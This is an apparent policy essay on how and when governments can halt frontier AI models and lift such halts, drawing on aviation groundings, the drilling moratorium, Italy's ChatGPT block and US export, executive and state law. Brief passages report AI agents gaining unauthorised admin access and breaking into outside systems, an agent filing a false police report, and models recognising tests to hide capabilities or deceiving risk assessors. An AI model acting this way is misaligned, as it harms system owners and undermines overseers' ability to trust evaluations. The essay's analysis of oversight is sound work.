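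If a model's conduct in a test harms someone outside the test, a government should be able to act on that harm as it would on any other. If the effects stay inside the test, officials should ask whether the conduct also occurs when the company uses the model in practice. For a public service, that means testing with the safeguards on. A model used internally may run without those safeguards, so a test without them can closely match actual use, and the same result is then much stronger evidence that the conduct occurs in use.

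By this standard, a government could reasonably have ordered OpenAI to suspend its research model on July 5, when the company found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. Six days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. An order to withdraw the public version of GPT-5.6 would have required evidence that that version behaved the same way with its safeguards on.

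## How much evidence it takes to impose a halt and to lift one

On July 5, no official could have known that OpenAI's agents would later break into Hugging Face. Whether the evidence available that day was enough to justify a suspension depends on the burden of proof and the standard of proof. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The government loses if it has to show that the system is dangerous, and the developer loses if it has to show that the system is safe. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be.

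### Burden and standard

If nobody has tested a new model, whether it can be deployed depends only on who has the burden of proof. The model stays available if the government must show danger, and stays off the market if the developer must show safety. Once there is some evidence, the standard of proof matters. Suppose testers estimate a 2% chance that a release will lead to a serious attack. A government that must show that harm is likely can't act on that estimate, but one that must show only that harm is possible can.

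The standard "cannot be ruled out" requires only that a danger be possible, and it also shifts the burden of proof, because the halt lasts until someone's tests exclude the danger. Perez notes that OpenAI applied this standard to its own model Astra in August. The standard was workable because OpenAI had defined the danger in advance and could run more tests. A government that used it without defining the danger could halt any frontier model, since nobody can rule out every serious harm.

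In aviation, the burden of proof shifts between the manufacturer and the regulator. A manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the safety rules before airlines can carry passengers in it. Once the design is approved, the regulator has to determine that an emergency exists before it can ground the aircraft. After a grounding, the manufacturer has to show that the fault is gone. American AI developers do not need approval before a release, so officials considering a halt may have no earlier proof of safety to rely on.

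### Comparing the two errors

A government can make two mistakes. It can halt a model that would have done no harm, or leave a model available that goes on to cause a disaster. The second mistake is usually much worse but also much less likely to happen, so officials have to weigh size against probability. A halt is worth its cost when:

added probability of harm × size of the harm > benefit lost per day × number of days

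The added probability is the chance of harm with the model available minus the chance without it, so it already accounts for marginal risk.

In this invented example, a model could enable an attack that does $50 billion in damage. A halt would last 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, and would cost users $10 million a day, or $190 million in all. The halt is worth it if the model would add more than 0.38 percentage points to the chance of the attack during that time, because the expected loss prevented would then exceed $190 million. At 0.1 percentage points, the halt would prevent an expected loss of only $50 million, compared with $500 million at 1 percentage point.

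The break-even probability falls as the harm grows, so no single standard of proof suits every danger. It is 50% for an attack that does $380 million in damage and 0.038% for one that does $500 billion. If officials always had to show that harm was more likely than not, they would often have to wait too long to prevent harms more than about twice as large as the cost of the halt.

The formula does not account for some losses being permanent. An operator can restore a hosted model the morning after a halt, but nobody can reverse deaths or recall published weights. This is a reason to order a halt somewhat below the break-even point, although a halt can also do lasting damage if it bankrupts a firm that depends on the model.

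It also adds together losses that fall on different people. The developer and its customers bear the losses from a halt, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. A developer that decides alone has a reason to count its own lost revenue in full and discount what strangers might lose.

The most serious weakness is that nobody can justify the probability estimate. In the example, the right decision at 0.1% differs from the right decision at 1%, and no existing test can reliably distinguish the two. Officials can still calculate the break-even point and ask whether the evidence shows that the probability is clearly above or below it. If they can't tell, they should look for an inexpensive way to find out.

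A short halt can give officials time to do that. Suppose the 1% risk in the example comes from a one-in-ten chance that a newly reported jailbreak is universal and, if it is, a one-in-ten chance of the attack within 19 days. Testers need two days to find out whether the jailbreak is universal. Halting the model for those two days costs $20 million, and officials would extend the halt for the other 17 days, at a further $170 million, only if the jailbreak proved universal. The average cost is then $37 million instead of $190 million, with the same protection if the test is reliable. If the total risk were only 0.1%, officials should run the test while the model stays available, because the expected loss from two more days of exposure would be about $5 million, less than the $20 million cost of the halt.

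### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had to decide twice whether to ground Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

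The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to such a failure and then estimated the remaining risk. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA staff predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing did not fix MCAS. They expected a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

The estimate of fifteen crashes was a weaker case for grounding than it sounds, because it covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Spread evenly, it comes to about one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. With about 350 aircraft in service and the repair expected in seven months, the chance of a crash before then would have been about 2%. On those figures, one could at least argue for letting the aircraft fly until the repair was ready.

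The figures were wrong because FAA staff had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. If one pilot in ten had failed, the chance of a crash before the repair would have been about 20%. The FAA's estimate depended on a guess even though the agency had a recognised method and decades of accident data. Officials who estimate the risk from an AI model have much less data and less established methods.

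When the estimate became public, the FAA said it had used the figure to support its warning to pilots. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) quotes Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chair, as saying the agency had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed on March 12. That evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said his agency had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

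He changed his mind within a day. On the morning of March 13, Boeing staff showed the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, the overlaid flight paths of the two aircraft. They also described a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami then told Elwell they had to ground the fleet.

Elwell's order, published as the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), refers only to "the possibility of a shared cause". He did not find that MCAS had caused either crash, and he gave no estimate of the chance of a third. The possibility was well supported, though, because two aircraft of a nearly identical design had crashed in similar ways within five months, killing 346 people. Regulators elsewhere were right to act earlier on less evidence, because another crash could have happened while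 the FAA waited.

The order was also better made than the one against Anthropic. Elwell published his reasons and told those affected how to ask a federal appeals court for review. He let planes already in flight land and allowed flights without passengers for testing and repairs. An AI order could similarly keep a model available to the people testing and fixing it.

However, the FAA waited for two disasters. A government that waited for two disasters before halting a model capable of causing $50 billion in damage would have waited much too long.

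### The drilling moratorium and the scope of a halt

Officials also need evidence that a halt covers the right things. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting a huge oil spill. On May 28, the Interior Department suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells, including 33 that already had permits, for six months. Companies that served the rigs sued, and on June 22 Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010).

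The law allowed a suspension in response to a "threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm", which is not a demanding standard. Feldman's main objection was that the department had not connected its findings to the scope of its order:

- Its report dealt with Deepwater Horizon and did not analyse the danger from the other rigs, most of which had passed inspection since the explosion.
- The report seemed to define deep water as more than 1,000 feet, but the moratorium began at 500 feet.
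- The department did not appear to have considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.
- It had not worked out how long the safety measures would take, so it could not explain why the halt should last six months.

The report's summary also suggested that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium. Eight of them said publicly that they disagreed with it.

Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* quotes David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group, arguing that the government could reasonably ground every 747 after a crash until it knew the cause. Feldman used the same comparison to argue the opposite, asking whether all airplanes are dangerous because one was. The 737 MAX grounding suggests that the answer depends on what the machines have in common. Aircraft of one model share a design, while rigs have different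 owners, equipment and crews.

But the rigs may have shared a weakness. The department had a study of shear rams, the blades that cut the drill pipe and seal a well as the last line of defence in an emergency. On three of the six rigs tested, the blades had failed to cut their samples. Feldman could not see how this justified a limit of 500 feet, and the department had not explained it. Still, the study was a better argument for a broad halt than anything the department put in its report.

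Everyone who uses a hosted AI model relies on the same weights, and usually on the same safeguards, so a flaw that one tester finds is likely to affect every user. Halting that model is like grounding the 737 MAX. Halting every frontier model because one developer's safeguards failed would be closer to the drilling moratorium, unless tests showed that the other developers' safeguards had failed too. A halt based on capability could more easily cover several developers, because evaluators can give all their models the same test.

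The companies' victory did not last, because the Interior Department withdrew the moratorium and issued another to the same effect. ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012), a legal summary, records an appeals court's ruling that the second ban did not violate Feldman's order. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill and the stricter rules that followed probably caused some of this, but the costs of a halt can continue after it ends. The formula leaves out those later costs if it covers only the days of the halt.

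### What Italy's block of ChatGPT cost users

The best measurements of the losses from an AI halt come from Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italian users with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. If only the Italians' output changed, the block was the likely reason.

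Overall, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in the chance that an Italian user produced something on a given day. Users did close fewer issues, which are reported bugs or requests for changes. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the 1.4% average.

Less experienced programmers became more productive. Their chance of producing something rose by about two percentage points from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not spot, though it may have been distracting them. The effect peaked two days into the working week and then shrank.

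*Beyond Code* (2025) found a larger loss, an immediate 8.7% fall in the productivity of users in Italy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, had found only a brief disruption. Programmers' loss of output was therefore probably between too small to measure and just under a tenth, at least in the first days.

Both estimates may be too low, because many Italians got around the block. Searches for virtual private networks and use of Tor, both of which hide a user's location, jumped within days. Programmers could also still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, so the studies measured only the loss of one product.

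ChatGPT in 2023 was also much weaker than the models of 2026, which programmers trust with whole tasks, so a halt today would probably disrupt each user's work more. Researchers could not repeat the Italian method on the June shutdown, because Fable 5 disappeared in every country at once and there was no unaffected country to compare against. They could instead compare its heavy users with people who had relied on a rival model.

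An estimate of the harm a halt does to users should count only what they lose after switching to the next best tool. A good substitute reduces this loss, but it also makes the halt less useful because attackers can switch too.

### What tests can prove

Before an AI model has caused a disaster, most of the evidence for halting it comes from tests. Tests are better at proving danger than safety, so a developer that has to show safety must rely mostly on weaker evidence.

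A pass is much weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and their test catches 90% of the models that have it and never flags one that doesn't. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. But if half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and hide the capability, the test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%.

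A failed test is good evidence of danger if the evaluators have checked for cheating. Officials can therefore order a halt because of a bad result, but they need other evidence before treating a good result as proof of safety. Records of the model's behavior in ordinary use are especially helpful, because the model is less likely to treat ordinary work as a test.

It is harder to judge whether there is enough evidence to impose or lift a halt when AI systems help produce that evidence. Perez cites a warning in Anthropic's safety policy that future systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might also be able to deceive people and obscure evidence. The policy calls for "very high evidentiary standards" in such cases. Perez considers this a poor answer because strict standards don't help if the evidence is false.

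Even when the evidence is honest, the developer holds most of it, and usually designs the tests and interprets the results. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found only two risk-based triggers for stopping a system that did not depend on the regulated company's own judgement. Aviation has more checks. Airlines employ their own engineers and monitor their own flight data, and independent investigators study crashes. The FAA still learned the decisive facts about the 737 MAX from Boeing, and it learned about the 2012 simulator test too late.

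One remedy is to let the burden of proof depend on how open the developer is. If a company shared its test results and gave outside evaluators proper access, the government would have to show danger. If the company refused, officials could assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable, and the company would have to show safety. This would remove the advantage of hiding bad results, but it would be fair only if officials asked for material they needed and could keep it secret.

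The standard should also rise with the length of the halt. Credible evidence of a specific and grave danger should be enough to justify a halt of a few days, especially if testers can use that time to learn more. A halt of several months needs stronger evidence, because by then officials will have had time to collect it.

### Conditions for lifting a halt

Officials should lift a halt when the system is no longer dangerous enough to justify the losses the halt causes, even if some danger remains. If they would not halt the model on today's evidence, the earlier halt is not a reason to keep it offline. They may reasonably ask for more proof from a developer whose previous assurances were false.

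The FAA has grounded aircraft without setting a date for their return. It grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013, and let it fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. Accident investigators did not finish their report on one of the incidents until November 2014. The 737 MAX also returned on proof of repair, without depending on a completed investigation. This is a useful precedent for AI, because a developer may be able to stop a model from misbehaving long before anyone can explain the behaviour.

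The 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, until November 2020. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists four changes that it required:

- new flight-control software to prevent MCAS from activating by mistake;
- a cockpit alert for when the aircraft's two sensors disagree;
- new and revised procedures in the flight manual;
- new routes for some of the wires that control the tail.

Airlines also had to test each aircraft's sensors and make a readiness flight before returning it to service. The FAA approved each American airline's new pilot training separately, and foreign regulators reviewed the design changes themselves. The FAA added in its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* that it would act to restrict foreign aircraft if their home regulator required neither the new design nor something equally safe.

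These conditions are specific enough for an outsider to check. But the government never published the conditions for Fable 5's return, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether Anthropic met them or officials relaxed them.

Long halts tend to reveal new problems. The House committee noted that while the 737 MAX was grounded, inspectors and engineers found weakened wing parts and further software faults. The FAA could hardly have ignored them. But anyone who studies a frontier model for long enough will find another jailbreak, and a government that made fixing each one a condition of lifting the halt would never let the model return. Officials should add a condition only if the new problem would have justified a halt on its own.

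Someone other than the developer should confirm the repair under conditions close to real use. In January 2020, new software that had worked in simulators stopped both flight-control computers on a 737 MAX test aircraft from starting properly. A developer that tests a new classifier only on the reported jailbreak could similarly miss a failure that appears in real use. The checkers should also be somewhat independent of the officials who ordered the halt, who may not want to admit that it was unnecessary or has gone on too long.

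Restoring access to a few users first limits the damage if the repair fails and produces evidence about whether it worked. If a model handles 30,000 attempted attacks and none succeeds, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 similar attacks would succeed. But trusted customers seldom attack the model, so their using it without incident is weak evidence that its safeguards work. During the first stage, the government or the developer would need to pay skilled people to try to break those safeguards.

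A hosted model can return to service faster than an aircraft because the developer can repair it for everyone at once. Perez describes a 2023 American recall in which about two million Tesla cars received a software update and stayed on the road. If a developer can install and test a repair within hours, officials may not need to take the model offline.

Perez proposes that an emergency order halting an AI system have both an end date, like the drilling moratorium, and conditions for lifting it, like the FAA's groundings. Neither of those earlier halts had both. The order would expire after a short period unless officials renewed it on fresh evidence that it was still necessary. It would also specify the conditions for resuming operation and who may certify that the developer has met them.

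Without an expiry date, the government can keep a model offline by doing nothing, and officials who fear blame for an attack have little reason to lift the order. The main objection to an expiry date is that a developer might wait for the order to lapse, but officials can renew it if the danger is real and they have kept collecting evidence.

The case for expiry is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because a faulty aircraft stays just as dangerous until someone repairs it, while the benefit of halting a model shrinks as rivals catch up. In the first example, a halt costing $10 million a day was worth continuing as long as it lowered the chance of a $50 billion attack by at least 0.02 percentage points a day. If that reduction started at 0.05 points and new rival models halved it every month, the halt would stop being worth its cost after about 40 days, even if the developer had repaired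 nothing.

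## What American law allows now

Perez proposes letting officials halt an AI system for a limited time and on stated conditions, but no American statute gives them that power. Officials who want to stop a model have to use an export law, persuade the developer, or go to court. These options differ in what they can stop, how fast they work, and who can review the decision.

| Tool | What it can stop | Speed | Review |
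|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Foreign nationals' access to a named model, or everyone's if the company can't tell them apart | Hours | Very limited |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing without the developer's consent | Up to 30 days of government testing | None |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nothing directly; the state can seek fines | Incident reports due within days | Courts decide on fines |
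| White House accord | Nothing | Depends on the company | The company's own board |
| Court injunction | Conduct that a judge finds probably unlawful | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Higher courts |

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and normally publishes a list of controlled items. BIS can bypass that process by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement as soon as the company receives it. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*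 explains that the letters usually concern particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and that a public rule often follows.

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, the rule on military intelligence users, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such users. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for finding such a risk, but they call a worldwide restriction on these grounds unprecedented.

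An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a Chinese engineer in California reads the controlled design of an American chip, the law treats this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule exempts American citizens and lawful permanent residents, but it covers many foreign employees of AI companies.

It is less clear what a developer exports when a foreigner uses a hosted model. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

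- The weights: these fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect some foreign employees and no ordinary users.
- The outputs: the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, but most answers would not.
- Access to the running model: this is what the June letter restricted, and it has the weakest legal basis.

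Much of the case against treating access as an export comes from BIS's own statements. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. It explained in a 2016 rule that a "release" has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. Fable 5 users typed questions and received answers without seeing the weights or the code.

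In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power now. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because courts are wary of using a later bill to interpret an older statute.

The government would most likely reply that users can extract some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The risk of distillation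 is a better reason to limit bulk queries than to cut off a hospital that sends a few hundred a day.

The regulations also exempt software that is already in wide circulation. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exemption for its hosted models. The exemption might apply more clearly to model weights that anyone can download. If so, export controls would be least useful against open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

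Courts have little room to review these decisions. The 2018 Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its statutory powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that BIS had clearly exceeded its statutory powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

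No judge therefore ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export, and the government can use the same theory again. An 18-day halt can easily end before a court decides anything. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but that was the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Given the arguments made since, the government would probably have had trouble defending the ban on all access, although limited judicial review would have helped it.

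The president could instead try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows restrictions on many kinds of transactions with foreigners. The Treasury Department has already used it to bar some cloud services to Russia. The Harvard Law Review considers it an even weaker basis, because Congress excluded "informational materials" from the president's powers under that law, and a model's answers may qualify. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

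Both laws concern dealings with foreigners, so neither is suited to stopping an American criminal from using an American model. The June letter cut off all users only because Anthropic could not tell which ones were foreign. A developer that verified nationality could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans, which would leave the government with a much weaker tool.

### Executive Order 14409

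Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

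- ask the government whether a model in development qualifies;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The test covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that resisted its developer's control, would not qualify on those grounds. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release, so a model meant only for internal use would not trigger it.

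Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although some press reports described them as a review before public release. It adds that Trump neither defined these partners nor limited how long they could have exclusive access. A developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model within this group indefinitely.

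The order also does not specify what happens if the testers and the developer disagree after 30 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, though it might face retaliation. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The shorter period makes staffing more important, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the process, has lost about a third of its staff under Trump.

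In his order, Trump disclaimed any intention to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, but the disclaimer gives developers limited protection. It applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore send Anthropic its letter without violating the order. A company also couldn't have sued over the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

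The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House that week, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

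If the test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government. But these risks don't justify hiding the procedure. Officials could publish the deadlines, the name of the person who makes the final decision, and how to contest it without revealing anything about cyberattacks.

### GPT-5.6 and the claim of licensing in practice

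OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said officials had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

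The government had not finished its framework at that point. Perez attributes the government's influence over the release to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined the arrangement by May 2026. Neither the unfinished framework nor the agreements gave officials the legal power to delay GPT-5.6.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre is a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, but others have reached the same conclusion. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, recalls having predicted an involuntary licensing regime when Trump signed the order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*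 (2026) says Lutnick's letter effectively created a licensing regime.

An ordinary licensing system makes it illegal to act without permission. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's two best models offline within hours, and it had good reason to think it could be next. A request backed by that threat works much like a licence requirement. Anthropic, the one company that officials have accused of refusing to fix or withdraw a model, received its letter the same day.

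The claim is convincing for June and early July but harder to assess for later releases, because outsiders can't see the framework or tell whether a company delayed a model under pressure or for its own reasons. OpenAI, for example, said it delayed Astra in August because of its own safety policy.

A formal licensing system would also give developers protections they lack now. A statute could set criteria and a deadline, and require written reasons that a court could review. The Center for American Progress warns that under the current arrangement, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in. No published rule would prevent these hypothetical abuses.

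Large developers may still prefer the informal arrangement. Just Security's essay on the order argues that it lets leading companies help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, which could make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. OpenAI's complaint about the GPT-5.6 process suggests that these benefits have limits, at least when officials delay a company's launch.

### Reporting duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

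California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to disclose information. Under SB 53, a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours.

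Neither law lets an official stop a model. Perez says the state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no power to interrupt a system. A California developer chooses many of the safety measures in its own framework, so a developer that honestly describes weak measures and follows them may comply with most of the law and still release a dangerous model.

California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with revenue of $24 million a day takes in that much every hour. The fine might discourage a company from hiding an incident, but it is far too small to make a company withdraw a profitable model. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

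Disclosure can still make a halt easier. A report to California might give federal officials the evidence they need to act under another law, or help a court decide whether a company knew about a danger. Disclosure helps only if the duty to report covers the incident, which is doubtful for the break-in at Hugging Face.

Trump wants to replace state laws like these with a single federal policy. In a December 2025 executive order, he told his advisers to work with Congress on legislation that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

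### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up a board committee to review the findings.

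Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested an oversight committee of about ten people. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and the accord gives no official the power to act on them. If an auditor found that a model could escape its developer's control, the directors would decide whether to keep it running, and they have a financial interest in doing so.

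Some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to do so. Outside auditors could still make a difference if directors took their warnings seriously, especially since OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings months before the company's agents began breaking into outside systems. The signatories did not rule out turning the steps into law later. Amodei called the accord only "a start". On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth, so he seems unlikely to push for a stronger version.

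### Lawsuits to stop development

A court can order a company to stop doing something even if no agency can. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used court orders and settlements to restrict technology before. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after the FTC accused it of failing to prevent harm from false matches. The FTC is now investigating AI companies and sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents on October 14, 2026, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Such investigations usually take too long to help in an emergency.

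States can also sue. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT was unsafe. In late September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October.

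In the broadest case, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Such an order would go well beyond halting one deployment and would also pause training.

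The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They object to five practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks;
- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe;
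- releasing systems that break into other people's computers;
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to contain.

The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other plaintiffs, also argues that this conduct is a public nuisance. To support its case, it cites incidents such as the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health database, and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It also cites executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

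The claim about hacking has the best evidence, because agents did break into other people's systems and unauthorised access is often a crime. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies are legally responsible for what the agents did. Their objection to developing artificial general intelligence is weaker, since no California statute bans it. Amodei's estimate shows that he knows about the danger, but it does not prove that his company is breaking the law.

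To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs here say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the companies' models. That argument could succeed, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

The order the plaintiffs want may be too broad even if they win on some points. The incidents at the start of their complaint involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A judge could ask what those incidents prove about Meta, much as Judge Feldman asked what one exploded rig proved about the others. An order that barred a named company from testing agents without proper isolation would be easier to justify and enforce.

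None of the defendants had filed a response by November 13, and no court had ruled. Even if the suit fails, the companies may first have to hand over internal safety records, which could help a legislature or regulator decide whether to halt deployments in the future.

### Constitutional limits on a release veto

A president needs legal authority to veto AI releases. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. A Just Security essay argues that courts would quickly block mandatory AI licensing if it had no plausible basis in statute.

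An old statute may not be enough either. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Court has required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a new power of great economic and political importance. Control over the release of every frontier model would probably be such a power. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied this rule to national security or foreign policy, so the government could reasonably argue that it does not apply to export controls. That argument would be stronger for a short restriction on one model than for a permanent system for all models.

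Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026, and Swenson reports that they have stressed the need to regulate AI. The elections alone did not change any of the powers described here. The new members take office in January 2027, and Trump can veto any bill they pass.

Even a clear statute would have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that prevents speech before it happens. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People do not exchange ideas by reading a model's weights, although they do read its answers.

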